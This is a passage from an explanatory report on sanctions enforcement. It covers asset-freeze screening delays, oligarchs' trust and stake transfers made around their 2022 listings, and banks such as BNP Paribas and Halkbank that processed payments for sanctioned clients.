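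FATF's evaluators assess whether a country's laws and institutions can meet the standard, and they have often found countries too slow. They do not measure how quickly each bank blocks accounts, so even a good rating does not show whether a bank like MidFirst could act within 84 minutes. The British figures suggest that many firms could not. About a third of the firms the FCA reviewed did not report loading list changes within a day, and most took longer than one working day to resolve an alert about a customer. Firms that suspend an account while they investigate can still meet the standard if their lists are up to date.

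In the EU, part of the delay has come before any bank received a new name. A UN listing does not by itself oblige European banks to freeze anything. The EU must first draft, approve and publish a regulation of its own that includes the name. For example, the Security Council listed Qadhafi and members of his family on 26 February 2011, and the EU regulation that froze their funds was dated 2 March. Even a bank that reacted within a minute would have been four days behind the UN, unless its own country had acted sooner.

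FATF's evaluators repeatedly criticised this gap between UN listings and EU action in reports on EU countries during the 2010s. Some governments closed it with national law. Britain, then an EU member, introduced rules in 2017 that gave new UN listings temporary effect at home until the EU acted. The EU's own designations avoid the gap because they normally take effect on publication, but the people listed can read them as soon as everyone else can.

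### Payments that settle in ten seconds

The EU's Instant Payments Regulation, adopted in 2024, leaves banks almost no time to stop an individual payment. A bank that offers instant transfers in euros must deliver the money within ten seconds, at any hour of any day. Eurozone banks have had to accept such payments since January 2025 and to offer them to customers since October 2025.

Staff cannot review an alert in the ten seconds allowed for an instant payment, so banks that screened every such payment would have to reject each one that produced a false alarm. The regulation therefore requires each bank to check its customers, rather than each payment, against the EU's asset-freeze lists at least once a day and immediately after a new designation takes effect. During an instant transfer, the two banks must not check the payer or the payee against those lists again. They can still screen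 for other purposes, such as money laundering or American sanctions.

Screening customers can work better than screening payments if every bank follows the rule, with the payer's and payee's banks each responsible for checking their own customer. Each bank knows its customers' dates of birth and passport numbers, so it can distinguish a listed person from a namesake more reliably than it could using only the name on a payment. Banks can also review doubtful matches before the customer tries to pay anyone.

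The arrangement depends heavily on how quickly banks act when required to act "immediately". MidFirst's vendor checked monthly, and a daily check alone would have caught 1.6 percent of the value. The duty to check after each new designation is meant to close that gap, but a bank must first receive the new list, check all its customers against it and suspend the matching accounts. A customer who reads the announcement before the bank has finished can send the whole balance to another country, and ten seconds later the bank can no longer stop the payment. If the recipient is not on a list, the receiving bank has no reason under this rule to stop it either.

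## Assets Russian oligarchs moved before they were sanctioned

Faster screening can catch money that leaves after a listing, but not property the target has already given away. Several of Russia's richest men rearranged their holdings around the time of the invasion of Ukraine, some within days of a freeze. In the best-documented cases, the owner on paper changed, usually to a child, a partner or a business associate whom no government had listed, while the assets stayed where they were and little money crossed a border.

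### What American banks reported

FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial intelligence unit, published a study of how Russian oligarchs moved their assets in December 2022. Banks and other financial firms in the United States must report transactions they find suspicious to FinCEN. From about 7,000 of these reports, FinCEN selected 454 that concerned oligarchs, senior Russian officials and people under sanctions. According to these reports, oligarchs passed money, companies and interests in trusts to relatives and associates around the time of the invasion. Some bought expensive goods or property. The reports also described unusual changes in payments to and from American companies and property linked to oligarchs.

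The reports covered tens of billions of dollars in suspicious activity, but that total doesn't measure how much money escaped. Banks report suspicious transactions, including some they refuse to carry out, and several banks may report the same money. For example, if an oligarch's company sends $100 million through two banks to his daughter's account at a third, and all three report the payment, they add $300 million to the total. That $300 million stays in the total even if OFAC then blocks the daughter's account and none of the money escapes.

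The figure also misses a good deal, because a trust can change its beneficiaries without making a payment, so its bank may see nothing to report. FinCEN chose the 454 reports for their subject, so they can't show how common such transfers were among rich Russians. The study is useful mainly as a description of methods of moving assets. Dates and sums for individual transfers come from leaked files, company announcements and court cases.

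### Warning time and transfer dates

Rich Russians had a clear public warning by 31 January 2022, about three and a half weeks before the invasion. That day Britain's foreign secretary, Liz Truss, told Parliament that the government would widen its powers to sanction people who mattered to the Kremlin, and the White House said it had prepared sanctions against members of the Russian elite. In the table, warning time runs from 31 January to the date the person who gave up the asset was first sanctioned.

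| Person and asset | Transfer | First listing | Warning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alisher Usmanov, interest in a family trust | 19 December 2017 | 28 February 2022 (EU) | 28 days |
| Roman Abramovich, ten trusts | early February 2022 | 10 March 2022 (Britain) | 38 days |
| Alexei Mordashov, stake in TUI | 28 February 2022 | 28 February 2022 (EU) | 28 days |
| German Khan and Alexei Kuzmichev, stakes in Alfa-Bank | March 2022 | 15 March 2022 (EU) | 43 days |
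| Said Kerimov, part of a stake in Polyus | 4 April 2022 | 8 April 2022 (EU) | 67 days |

Abramovich moved assets within days of the 2022 sanctions threats, about five weeks before he was sanctioned. Mordashov waited until the end of the warning period. Usmanov made his transfer more than four years before the EU listed him, so he cannot have been responding to the 2022 threats, although the United States had been sanctioning Russian businessmen since 2014.

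### Abramovich's ten trusts

Roman Abramovich, who then owned Chelsea Football Club, kept much of his fortune in offshore trusts. In early February 2022, his seven children became the beneficiaries of ten of these trusts, which held at least $4 billion, according to The Moscow Times' *Abramovich's Trusts Reorganized Before Russia Sanctions* (2023), based on a *Guardian* investigation of leaked files. OCCRP's *Abramovich's Kids, Lithuanian Citizens, Shield His Wealth from Sanctions* (2023) adds that the children received all of some trusts and part of others.

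A trust suits an oligarch who wants to move assets before being sanctioned, because a trustee holds the legal title and the beneficiaries only have a right to benefit. The trustee can replace the beneficiaries by changing a document. The same companies still hold the same accounts, so a bank screening names finds no match before or after the change.

One of the leaked files concerns a trust that owned an art collection worth about $963 million. Abramovich and his former wife, Dasha Zhukova, each had a half share in the trust until 4 February 2022, when he became a minority beneficiary, according to Bailiwick Express, a Jersey news site. OFAC's rule applies to ownership of 50 percent or more, so if OFAC treated the trust like a company, even a small cut in his share would have taken the collection outside the rule. But the United States had still not sanctioned Abramovich in January 2023,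 according to Arab News' *Abramovich’s trusts reorganized before Russia sanctions* (2023). Britain did sanction him, but its ownership test requires more than 50 percent, which he didn't have even before the change. British law also covers property that a sanctioned person controls, and a smaller share could have helped him argue that he didn't control the collection.

Naming new beneficiaries did not stop the authorities from acting. In April 2022 Jersey's Royal Court froze more than $7 billion of assets suspected of being connected to Abramovich, some located in Jersey and some owned by Jersey companies. At least one of the ten trusts, the Grano Trust, was based there, according to ICIJ's *Lithuania seeks new powers to strip citizenship*. The court could freeze the assets while investigators were still examining who really benefited from them, so its order doesn't prove that the transfers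 were a sham.

Two of Abramovich's children held Lithuanian passports when they became beneficiaries of the Grano Trust, and OCCRP suggests that this may have helped to protect the money. EU citizenship is a weak defence, though, since the EU froze Abramovich's own assets despite his Portuguese nationality.

He has challenged his EU listing in court and lost three times, most recently in September 2026. According to the General Court of the European Union's *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-358/25* (2026), he argued that the EU was exploiting his fame. Rewriting the trusts for his children did not affect his shares in the steel company Evraz and the metals producer Norilsk Nickel, which the court found were reason enough to list him.

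### Mordashov's shares in TUI and Nordgold

Alexei Mordashov, the main owner of the steelmaker Severstal, held about a third of TUI, a German travel company. On 28 February 2022, the day the EU sanctioned him, he transferred control of most of this stake to Ondero, a company in the British Virgin Islands. The stake was worth about $1.4 billion. TUI announced the change on 4 March but did not know who owned Ondero.

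Two weeks later, on 18 March, TUI (2022) reported that Ondero's controlling shareholder was Marina Mordashova, whom EU documents describe as Mordashov's life partner. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) had found her name in the Pandora Papers, a leak of offshore company records. She had set up Ondero's parent company in 2018 with about $40 million that came from Mordashov. The parent company therefore already existed when he needed it, though its age also fits her later claim that the family had been planning for succession.

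Germany stopped the transfer without proving that anyone had evaded sanctions. Its economy ministry can review foreign purchases of stakes in German companies, and it opened a review in mid-March. TUI's *Übernahmerechtliche Angaben*, part of its 2022 annual report, explains that the transfer had no legal effect until the ministry approved it or ran out of time to decide. The time limit would start only when Ondero or Mordashova supplied the missing information. TUI therefore continued to treat the shares as Mordashov's, and Germany did not have to settle whether he had signed them away a few hours before or after the EU listing.

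The freeze also cost him most of his influence over the company. In 2023 TUI issued new shares worth €1.8 billion, and its biggest shareholder could not take part because of EU sanctions, according to GlobalCapital's *TUI launches €1.8bn recap to refinance German state aid*. The next edition but one of TUI's *Übernahmerechtliche Angaben* put his stake at 10.87 percent, down from 30.91 percent. The new shares explain the whole fall. TUI had first merged every ten old shares into one, leaving 178.5 million, and the share issue raised the number to 507.4 million:

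30.91% × 178.5 million ÷ 507.4 million = 10.87%

He evidently still had all his shares, and TUI's board assumes that nobody can sell or vote them, according to *Subscribed capital* in the company's report for 2025.

Mordashov also transferred his stake in Nordgold, a gold mining company, to Mordashova. Bove (2022), in *Meet Russia’s richest man who just transferred $1 billion of his empire*, valued the stake at about $1.1 billion from a filing in Britain on 2 March. The EU sanctioned Mordashova herself on 3 June, 95 days after the TUI transfer. In its reasons, which OpenSanctions reproduces, the EU cited both transfers and put their combined value at more than €1.5 billion.

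Mordashova asked the General Court to annul her listing. She said that she was no longer married to Mordashov and that the shares were part of succession planning, according to Comsure's *EU interprets the 'close family member' criterion* (2024). The court ruled against her in the *Judgment of the General Court (First Chamber) of 11 September 2024* (2024). It held that it was enough that she had benefited from a leading businessman in a way that could lead to sanctions evasion, and that the EU did not have to show she had helped anyone evade sanctions. Mordashov's spokesperson told ICIJ that he had always followed Russian and international law.

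### Relatives and associates whom nobody had listed

Before June 2023, the EU had to show that a relative was associated with a listed person. It then changed its rules so that it could also list close family members who benefit from leading businesspeople. But in June 2025 the General Court annulled the EU's decision to keep Pavel Ezubov on the list. The EU had alleged that his cousin, the metals magnate Oleg Deripaska, had transferred large assets to him, including a luxury hotel. According to eucrim's *CJEU Rulings on Restrictive EU Measures against Russia*, the court found too little proof that Ezubov had benefited.

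Relatives who hold an oligarch's assets can also sell them before being sanctioned themselves. Suleiman Kerimov gave his stake in the gold producer Polyus to his son Said in 2015, three years before the United States sanctioned Suleiman. On 4 April 2022, Said's holding company sold Polyus shares worth about $6.3 billion to another Russian businessman, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sanctioned Russian’s Family Sells $6 Billion Stake in Gold Miner* (2022). The sale cut the family's stake from 76 to 46 percent, and the EU sanctioned Said four days later.

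If OFAC had decided that the father still had an interest in his son's shares, a 76 percent stake would have made Polyus a blocked company. The sale cut the stake to 46 percent, which protected Polyus from the 50 percent rule for about 13 months, until OFAC designated the company itself in May 2023. The price was not disclosed, so outsiders cannot tell whether the family received full value.

The owners of Alfa-Bank, Russia's largest private bank, made a similar change in March 2022. Mikhail Fridman, German Khan, Alexei Kuzmichev and Petr Aven together held about 83 percent of its parent company, and the EU had put all four on its sanctions list by 15 March. Khan and Kuzmichev passed their shares to Andrei Kosogov, a longtime associate who was not on the list. That left Fridman and Aven with a combined stake of about 45 percent. The bank had little time to benefit, because Britain froze its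 assets on 24 March and the United States blocked it on 6 April.

When a government sanctions a company by name, it no longer matters what percentage of the company a sanctioned person owns. This is a blunter measure because it also affects the company's other shareholders, staff and customers. The government also has to know that the company matters, and while Polyus and Alfa-Bank are well known, a shell company with an account in Guernsey may never be noticed.

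Since 2022 the EU has required listed people to declare their assets in member states, and it treats failure to do so as evasion. Fridman, Aven, Khan and others sued, but the General Court upheld the requirement in *Sanctions économiques à l’encontre de la Russie* (2024), reasoning that it was justified by the need to counter legal and financial arrangements that make evasion easier. The declarations can help after a listing, but only if the owner admits to an interest in the assets.

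### Different listing dates

Western governments tried to act together in 2022, but they often listed the same man weeks or months apart.

| Person | EU | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alisher Usmanov | 28 February 2022 | 3 March 2022 | 3 March 2022 |
| Roman Abramovich | 15 March 2022 | 10 March 2022 | not listed by January 2023 |
| Alexei Mordashov | 28 February 2022 | 15 March 2022 | 2 June 2022 |
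| Mikhail Fridman | 28 February 2022 | 15 March 2022 | 11 August 2023 |

Oligarchs sanctioned by one government could expect others to follow. Fridman had more than 17 months between the European freeze and the American one, during which US law did not require anyone to block his property. Mordashov had three months. The United States listed Mordashova and two of his sons on the same day as him, according to Interfax's *U.S. adds Mordashov and family members, Severstal, Nordgold to sanctions list*, so he had no time to transfer assets to them between his American listing and theirs. OFAC still gave people dealing with Nordgold until 1 July to wind down their business with it.

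Britain was slow partly because its ministers had to prepare a legal case for each person. A spokesman for the prime minister defended the pace, saying the government wanted its sanctions to be legally enforceable. On 15 March 2022 a new law let ministers copy certain allies' sanctions listings under an urgent procedure, and they used it that day against hundreds of people.

The EU sanctioned Aven about two weeks before Britain did. Around the day of the EU listing, about $5 million moved to Britain from an account managed for him in Austria. The National Crime Agency later obtained court orders freezing accounts connected with him. Aven denied evading sanctions. Sending the money to a country that was about to sanction him would have been an odd way to hide it, but it would have been useful for paying bills in Britain.

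A transfer to a country that had not sanctioned the owner would have been harder to undo. These listings did not bind banks in Dubai, for example. The British prime minister's official spokesman said in March 2022 that people moving assets would find themselves unwelcome in the "vast majority of the Western world", but they could still go to many countries outside it.

### Usmanov's older trusts

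Alisher Usmanov, a metals and telecoms billionaire, says he gave up his assets long before anyone threatened to freeze them. After Britain sanctioned him, his spokesperson said that most of his British properties and his yacht had "long ago" been put into irrevocable trusts, according to The Independent's *Oligarch ‘had already sold mansions’ before hit by UK sanctions*. Usmanov could use them only as a tenant and had given his rights as a beneficiary to his family.

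The yacht *Dilbar*, worth about $600 million, was being refitted at a Hamburg shipyard when the EU imposed sanctions on Usmanov. German authorities impounded it in April 2022 after concluding that its legal owner was his sister, Gulbakhor Ismailova, who was by then also under sanctions (Henning 2022, *German authorities impound world's largest superyacht in Hamburg*). The EU listed her as the yacht's sole beneficial owner.

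Frankfurt's administrative court described the ownership of the yacht Dilbar in a judgment of 11 June 2026, translated in SuperYachtFan's *Press Release regarding the Ownership of the yacht Dilbar* (2026). A Cayman Islands company owns the yacht, a Cypriot company owns the Cayman one, and a Swiss trustee holds the Cypriot company's shares for a trust. Usmanov was a beneficiary until 19 December 2017, when his sister, Ismailova, took his place. The trust's rules exclude anyone under EU sanctions while the sanctions last. On the shipyard's reading of those rules, Ismailova stopped being a beneficiary on the day the EU sanctioned her and could have become one again when it lifted her sanctions in March 2025.

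Under a clause like this, sanctioning a person ends the interest in the trust that the state wants to freeze. The authorities then have to show that the person controls the trust in some other way. The Frankfurt court found insufficient evidence that Usmanov controlled the trust and ruled that the shipyard did not have to treat the yacht as frozen, but it allowed an appeal, according to The Moscow Times' *German Court Rules EU Sanctions No Longer Apply to Superyacht* (2026). In an earlier, separate case, a Hamburg court found that a newspaper had falsely claimed he owned the yacht, according to The Insider's *Hamburg court bars media from referring to Russian oligarch Alisher Usmanov*.

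The yacht had been stuck for more than four years by the time of the Frankfurt ruling. The shipyard explained that it would break its contract if it froze the yacht wrongly, but its managers could face prosecution if it released the yacht wrongly. Most holders facing that choice will keep the asset. Even if a trust wins in court, its beneficiaries may go without the use of its property for years.

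American judges reached a different result over another yacht, the $300 million *Amadea*. Eduard Khudainatov, a former head of the oil company Rosneft, says he owns it, while the US government says it belongs to Kerimov. In June 2026 an appeals court agreed that Khudainatov was probably a straw owner, someone who holds title for another person, and so had no standing to contest the seizure, according to Bloomberg Government's *Russian Billionaire Can’t Scuttle $300 Million Yacht Forfeiture* (2026). The two cases involved different evidence and different legal questions. Khudainatov had to show that he had a real interest in the *Amadea*, while in Frankfurt the shipyard won because the evidence did not sufficiently tie *Dilbar* to a listed person.

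Meduza's *The EU lifted sanctions on Russian billionaires Alisher Usmanov and Mikhail Fridman* reported that EU governments agreed on 22 September 2026 to remove both men from the sanctions list, in a deal that extended sanctions on more than 3,000 others for three years. Usmanov and Fridman remain under British and American sanctions. According to BlackSeaNews' *Снятие санкций ЕС не сильно поможет Фридману и Усманову*, European institutions will probably take those sanctions into account, so the two men may still struggle to get at their money.

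### Evidence from Russian banks

These cases came to light because somebody leaked a file, made an announcement or went to court, so they may not be typical. Studies of many targets can show whether targets commonly anticipate sanctions. The economists Mikhail Mamonov, Steven Ongena and Anna Pestova examined Russian banks after the annexation of Crimea, when Western governments imposed sanctions in stages between 2014 and 2019. Banks that were not sanctioned in the first round could guess that they might be in a later one.

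The researchers compared banks that eventually came under sanctions with similar banks that did not:

effect = change at targeted banks − change at similar untargeted banks

If a bank moved its assets home in 2014 and was sanctioned in 2017, a study that starts in 2017 will show little effect from the sanctions. The researchers therefore looked for changes starting from the first sanctions announcement, before most of the banks had been named.

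Researchers found that the targeted banks cut their foreign assets relative to other banks immediately after the first sanctions announcement, and that later announcements had little further effect. The targeted banks also borrowed more from abroad. Both changes reduced how much they could lose to a freeze, since a bank that owes money abroad has less to lose there than one with money on deposit.

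Banks are an imperfect comparison for oligarchs. Many of the targeted banks belonged to the Russian state or had close ties to it, so they may have reacted differently to the 2014 crisis for reasons other than sanctions. Banks can also sell foreign securities in a day, far faster than an oligarch can sell a third of a travel company. But the banks began responding when others were sanctioned, and a government that sanctions one group at a time gives the remaining targets the same warning.

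## Banks that kept paying sanctioned clients, from BNP Paribas to Halkbank

Some of Europe's largest banks kept making dollar payments for Sudan, Iran and Cuba long after the United States had cut those countries off from the dollar. Staff knew who the clients were and hid their names from the American banks that handled the money. In the ten years to April 2019, the Manhattan District Attorney's Office and its partners collected more than $13 billion from big banks. BNP Paribas, the largest bank in France, had agreed to pay nearly $9 billion.

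### Why a dollar payment can fall under US law

Dollar payments between banks in different countries usually pass through New York. In the years covered here, American sanctions banned exporting services from the United States to Sudan or Iran, and banned almost all financial dealings with Cuba. When a New York bank moved dollars between accounts for a Sudanese client, it was exporting a financial service to Sudan.

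The foreign bank that sent the payment is liable for causing the violation, because the International Emergency Economic Powers Act makes it a crime to wilfully cause a sanctions violation or conspire to commit one. A banker in Geneva who omits a Sudanese client's name from a payment sent to New York can therefore commit an American crime without leaving Switzerland.

This applies only if the dollars pass through the United States. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. BNP Paribas S.A.* (2014), a set of plea documents whose facts the bank admitted, describes how a Cuban borrower repaid a loan in dollars. The borrower and BNP both had accounts at another French bank, which moved the dollars between them by changing two entries in its own books, so no American bank was involved. BNP then moved the dollars to its own books in Paris, and that transfer had to clear in New York. American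 jurisdiction does not cover payments that never leave one foreign bank's books, which is one reason the United States has since 2023 also threatened foreign banks whose payments do not pass through New York.

Some Iranian payments through New York were legal until November 2008, because an exemption let American banks pass on Iran-related dollar payments between two banks that were neither American nor Iranian. The sanctions on Sudan and Cuba had no such exemption.

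### How the banks hid their clients

An American clearing bank seldom knows the customers who send and receive a foreign payment, so its screening can catch only what is written in the payment message. The European banks therefore left out anything that pointed to a sanctioned client.

Sanctioned clients sometimes asked banks to hide their names. At HSBC, payment messages carried notes such as "do not mention our name in NY", according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *HSBC Holdings Plc. and HSBC Bank USA N.A. Admit to Anti-Money Laundering*. Commerzbank, a German bank, assigned a group of employees in Frankfurt to amend Iranian payments so that American filters would not stop them, according to the department's *Commerzbank AG Admits to Sanctions and Bank Secrecy Violations*.

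Many banks also used cover payments. The sending bank gives the full details to the recipient's bank and sends the American bank a separate request to move the money, which doesn't name the customers. Banks also used this method for much lawful business, so a cover payment was not suspicious in itself. BNP's Geneva subsidiary further concealed its Sudanese clients by having unrelated banks make payments for them in the banks' own names.

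MidFirst Bank in Oklahoma had let money through by accident, but in these cases the screening worked if the payment message named the sanctioned party. In February 2006, American banks blocked three of BNP's Cuban payments because BNP's back-office staff had mentioned Cuban entities by mistake. BNP removed the references and sent the money again as a lump sum through another American bank. That bank had already blocked one of the three payments but did not know that the lump sum included it.

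### BNP Paribas

The United States blocked the Sudanese government's property in November 1997. Shortly afterwards, BNP's Geneva subsidiary became the only European correspondent of a Sudanese state bank, which told the country's main commercial banks to use BNP as well. By 2006, the subsidiary managed letters of credit (a bank's promises to pay a seller) for about a quarter of Sudan's exports and a fifth of its imports. The state bank's deposits there made up about half of Sudan's foreign currency assets.

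BNP admitted to moving $8.8336 billion illegally through the United States. Nearly half of this involved parties on OFAC's SDN List.

| Country | Period counted | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Sudan | July 2006 to June 2007 | $6.4 billion |
| Cuba | October 2004 to early 2010 | $1.747 billion |
| Iran | 2009, and December 2011 to November 2012 | $0.687 billion |

BNP had started making such payments before these dates, by 2000 for Cuba and by 2002 for Sudan. The total includes only payments it made after it had clear notice that they were illegal, so the dates it covers depend on what BNP's staff and lawyers knew.

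In 2004, regulators found serious weaknesses in how BNP's New York branch monitored payments for foreign clients. Executives then met in Geneva and decided to send payments for sanctioned countries through an unrelated American bank. That October, an American law firm advised that sanctions applied to every dollar payment cleared in the United States, but suggested that BNP might escape punishment if another bank did the clearing. The advice was wrong. It gave BNP some excuse for the Sudanese business but none for the Cuban business, because more than 96 percent of the Cuban transactions from 2002 onwards went through BNP's own New York branch.

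Compliance staff objected several times. In August 2005, a senior officer in Geneva told colleagues that the arrangement with the unrelated banks meant "we are circumventing the US embargo". At a meeting the next month, an executive from Paris dismissed such concerns and asked that nobody take minutes. After the three blocked Cuban payments in 2006, BNP's law firm advised the bank to consider getting out of its dollar loans to Cuba. A senior lawyer at the bank told the firm to stop work on the matter.

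By July 2006, further legal advice had left BNP without its excuse for doing business with Sudan, and the bank acknowledged in its own policy that foreign banks had to respect American sanctions when dealing in dollars. Senior compliance staff still approved the business that month because the relationship was old and the commercial stakes were significant. BNP processed the $6.4 billion in the table over the following year.

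In May 2007, OFAC officials questioned BNP's New York executives about the Sudanese payments, which led the bank to decide in June to end them. The Manhattan District Attorney's Office contacted BNP about possible sanctions violations in December 2009, and the Justice Department joined the case early in 2010.

BNP Paribas kept processing payments for a Dubai company owned by an Iranian energy group until November 2012, nearly three years after the bank had started an internal investigation and promised to cooperate, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. A British bank had blocked one of the company's payments in December 2011 and refused to deal with the company again, and the American branch of a German bank had rejected another payment in January 2012. BNP supplied no meaningful records from Geneva until May 2013, and those were heavily redacted because of Swiss bank secrecy. The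 delay made it harder to charge the individuals and other banks involved.

BNP agreed in June 2014 to plead guilty. It forfeited a sum equal to the payments and paid a fine on top:

$8,833.6 million + $140 million = $8,973.6 million

The prosecutors set the fine at twice the bank's gain from the offence, so the gain was $70 million, or less than 1 percent of the value processed. The total penalty was about 128 times the gain. Regulators also banned BNP from certain dollar transactions for a year, which Firstpost called unprecedented.

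### Five other banks

The last column counts the calendar years between the first known violation and the settlement.

| Bank | Conduct | Value processed | Settled | Penalty | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BNP Paribas | 2000–2012 | $8.8 billion | 2014 | $8.97 billion | 14 |
| HSBC | mid-1990s–2006 | $660 million | 2012 | $1.92 billion | about 17 |
| Standard Chartered | 2001–2007 | over $200 million | 2012 | $667 million | 11 |
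| Standard Chartered | 2007–2011 | $240 million | 2019 | $1.1 billion | 12 |
| Commerzbank | 2002–2008 | $263 million | 2015 | $1.45 billion | 13 |
| Société Générale | 2004–2010 | nearly $13 billion | 2018 | $1.34 billion | 14 |
| UniCredit | 2002–2011 | at least $393 million | 2019 | $1.3 billion | 17 |

Some of these penalties also cover other offences. HSBC's also covers its failure to stop drug cartels from laundering money, and OFAC's share for the sanctions violations was $375 million. Commerzbank's includes $300 million for victims of an accounting fraud at the Japanese company Olympus. American Banker's *Standard Chartered to pay $1B to end probes of Iran business* gives the sum for Standard Chartered's first settlement, and JD Supra gives the sum for its second, which includes a British penalty.

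The value and dates for UniCredit, an Italian group, are for its German subsidiary, which pleaded guilty. The dates come from the criminal charge, the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. UniCredit Bank AG*. The subsidiary mainly helped Iran's state shipping line, according to Willkie's *UniCredit Group banks agree to pay $1.3 billion to settle sanctions violations* (2019).

The violations lasted nearly eight years on average, and reaching a settlement took about six more, for an average lag of 14 years from first violation to settlement. The years of violations matter more for a freeze, because that is when clients were using money they should not have been able to move. Afterwards, prosecutors could do little about the lost money except punish the bank.

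The penalties bore little relation to the sums processed. Société Générale paid about ten cents for every illegal dollar, while Commerzbank paid more than five dollars. Yet *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against Société Générale S.A* (2018), from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, reports that Société Générale's top managers decided in December 2004 to end dollar payments on their Cuban loans as quickly as possible. They allowed the payments to continue in the meantime, and ending them took almost six years. About $10.3 billion of the $13 billion moved from 2005 onwards.

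### Why these sums don't measure leakage

A bank's total for payments processed is a flow, and a freeze catches a stock. Suppose a Sudanese bank keeps $10 million in Geneva, spends it all on imports each week, and refills the account from oil sales. If every payment clears in New York, the total after a year is:

52 × ($10 million out + $10 million in) = $1.04 billion

The account never held more than $10 million, so a freeze on any one day could not have blocked more than that. Most of Société Générale's illegal payments by value came from one credit facility for oil trade between a Dutch trading firm and a Cuban state company. As the bank lent money and collected repayments, the same dollars could count more than once toward the total.

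The clients would also have behaved differently if the banks had obeyed the sanctions. Sudan would hardly have kept sending payments to New York once American banks began blocking them. It would probably have moved more of its trade into euros, at some cost, and the United States would have blocked only the first few payments. The violations mostly spared sanctioned governments the cost of switching currencies, and the United States could otherwise have frozen only a small part of the money the banks processed.

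The totals also vary by agency. In its settlement with OFAC, Commerzbank admitted to 1,596 transfers worth about $147 million. The Justice Department's figure was $263 million. New York's banking regulator alleged 60,000 transfers worth $253 billion, more than 1,700 times OFAC's total. The law firm Steptoe found the basis for the New York figures unclear. They may include Iranian payments that the exemption allowed at the time.

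The published cases, however, understate the total scale of sanctions violations. In the decade to April 2019, American authorities penalised UniCredit and ten other banks, according to Lincoln Daily News, but several of the cases depended on luck. The Société Générale investigation began because other banks blocked two Sudanese payments in March 2012. The bank then disclosed $22.8 million of dealings with the Sudanese client and a few other violations, but did not mention its Cuban loans until October 2014, after investigators had required a wider review. If those two payments had gone through, the $13 billion might never have come to light.

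Prosecutors also leave out what they can't prove or can no longer charge. BNP's total excludes its Sudanese payments before July 2006. In 2006, a whistleblower at the bank complained about an executive, a US citizen, who was helping with Iranian government business. BNP told the authorities in December 2011, eight months after the deadline for prosecuting the executive had passed.

### Halkbank and Iran's oil money

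The case of Halkbank, a Turkish state bank, more closely resembled money escaping from frozen accounts. Turkey paid for Iranian oil and gas by putting money into Halkbank accounts in the names of Iran's central bank and its national oil and gas companies, according to the Office of Senator Schiff's *Letter to Acting AG Blanche re Halkbank* (2026), in which five Democratic senators criticised the case's outcome. American sanctions limited what Iran could do with the money, and prosecutors alleged that Halkbank helped Iran get around those limits.

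Cohen and Stempel (2026), in *Turkey's Halkbank, US Justice Department agree to resolve criminal charges*, put Halkbank's alleged transfers at $20 billion. Prosecutors said the bank converted oil revenue into gold and cash, and justified other transfers with records of food shipments that never took place. They also alleged that senior officials in Iran and Turkey took part in the scheme and protected it, some in return for bribes worth tens of millions of dollars.

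Only hundreds of millions of dollars, at most 5 percent of the $20 billion, passed through American banks. Most of the alleged leakage therefore took place where the United States had no bank it could give orders to and had relied on Halkbank to keep the money in place. The $20 billion is also a total of transfers over several years, so the accounts may not have held that much at once.

#### The witnesses and the charges

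Reza Zarrab, a Turkish-Iranian gold trader, pleaded guilty in 2017 to bank fraud, money laundering and conspiracy. He then testified against Mehmet Hakan Atilla, a Halkbank executive, whom a jury convicted in 2018. Atilla served most of a 32-month sentence, returned to Turkey in 2019 and denies wrongdoing. Law360's *USA v. Zarrab et al* describes Zarrab as the linchpin of the prosecution's case. Zarrab knew how the scheme worked because he took part in it, but he also had a strong reason to please the prosecutors. The court has since spared him further prison.

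Prosecutors charged Halkbank itself in October 2019 with six counts of fraud, money laundering and sanctions offences, allegedly committed between about 2012 and 2016. The bank pleaded not guilty. Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, called the case unlawful and "ugly".

#### Immunity

Halkbank's main defence was that American courts could not try it because it belonged to a foreign state. The trial judge rejected this in 2020. An appeals court agreed the next year, ruling that a US statute on foreign states' immunity makes an exception for commercial activity.

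In 2023, the Supreme Court held that the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act did not cover criminal cases and so did not protect Halkbank. But it told the appeals court to reconsider whether the bank had immunity under common law. The appeals court found in October 2024 that it did not. The Supreme Court let that decision stand a year later, by which time Halkbank's immunity claim had delayed a trial for more than five years.

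#### The 2026 agreement

The trial never took place. On 6 March 2026, Halkbank and the Justice Department signed a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors would drop the charges if the bank avoided transactions that benefit Iran and hired an outside expert to review its compliance. The bank paid nothing and did not admit wrongdoing. The previous autumn, Turkish officials had suggested settling for about $100 million, two sources told Reuters.

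The US government said settling the case had been an important part of its diplomacy with Turkey, which had helped arrange a ceasefire and the release of hostages in Gaza. The senators replied that the living hostages were already home, and that other companies that had signed such agreements under the same administration had paid millions unless they could show they had no money. They also pointed out that dealing with Iran through American banks was already illegal, so Halkbank had given up very little by promising not to do it.

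An accounting firm finished the compliance review on 11 May, and the court dismissed the charges on 17 June, according to Willkie's *U.S. authorities dismiss fraud, money laundering, and sanctions charges against Halkbank* (2026). Prosecutors cannot bring the charges again. Halkbank called the case "definitively and finally closed", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US court dismisses case against Türkiye's Halkbank*. The agreement came 14 years after the first alleged violation, the same as the average for the other banks.

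No court has decided whether Halkbank did what prosecutors alleged. Atilla's conviction and Zarrab's plea are strong evidence that the scheme existed and that at least one Halkbank executive took part, but they don't establish how much the bank's leadership knew or whether all $20 billion moved illegally.

### Whether penalties changed conduct

American officials believe that the settlements changed how banks behave. When Commerzbank settled in 2015, the Manhattan district attorney said that eight such settlements had led to a "transformation of compliance", and the head of criminal investigation at the US tax authority said that banks worldwide had fundamentally changed how they operate. These officials had brought the cases, so their opinion needs independent support.

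The banks spent more on compliance. HSBC replaced almost all its senior managers and took back bonuses from its top compliance officers. Standard Chartered set up a board committee on financial crime, blocked payment instructions sent from sanctioned countries, and had an outside monitor from 2015 to 2019, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Notice on Consent of Amended Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2019). The Justice Department dropped its case against Société Générale after the bank had met the department's terms for three years, Reuters reported. These measures show that the banks made an effort, but not how many illegal payments they prevented.

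Better evidence comes from banks that turned business away. The British bank dropped BNP's Dubai client in 2011, while BNP was still willing to serve it. Matvos and Neiman found that, after 2022, Western banks even closed correspondent accounts for unsanctioned Russian banks. These banks behaved very differently from BNP in 2006, though fear of new sanctions may have influenced them as well as the earlier fines.

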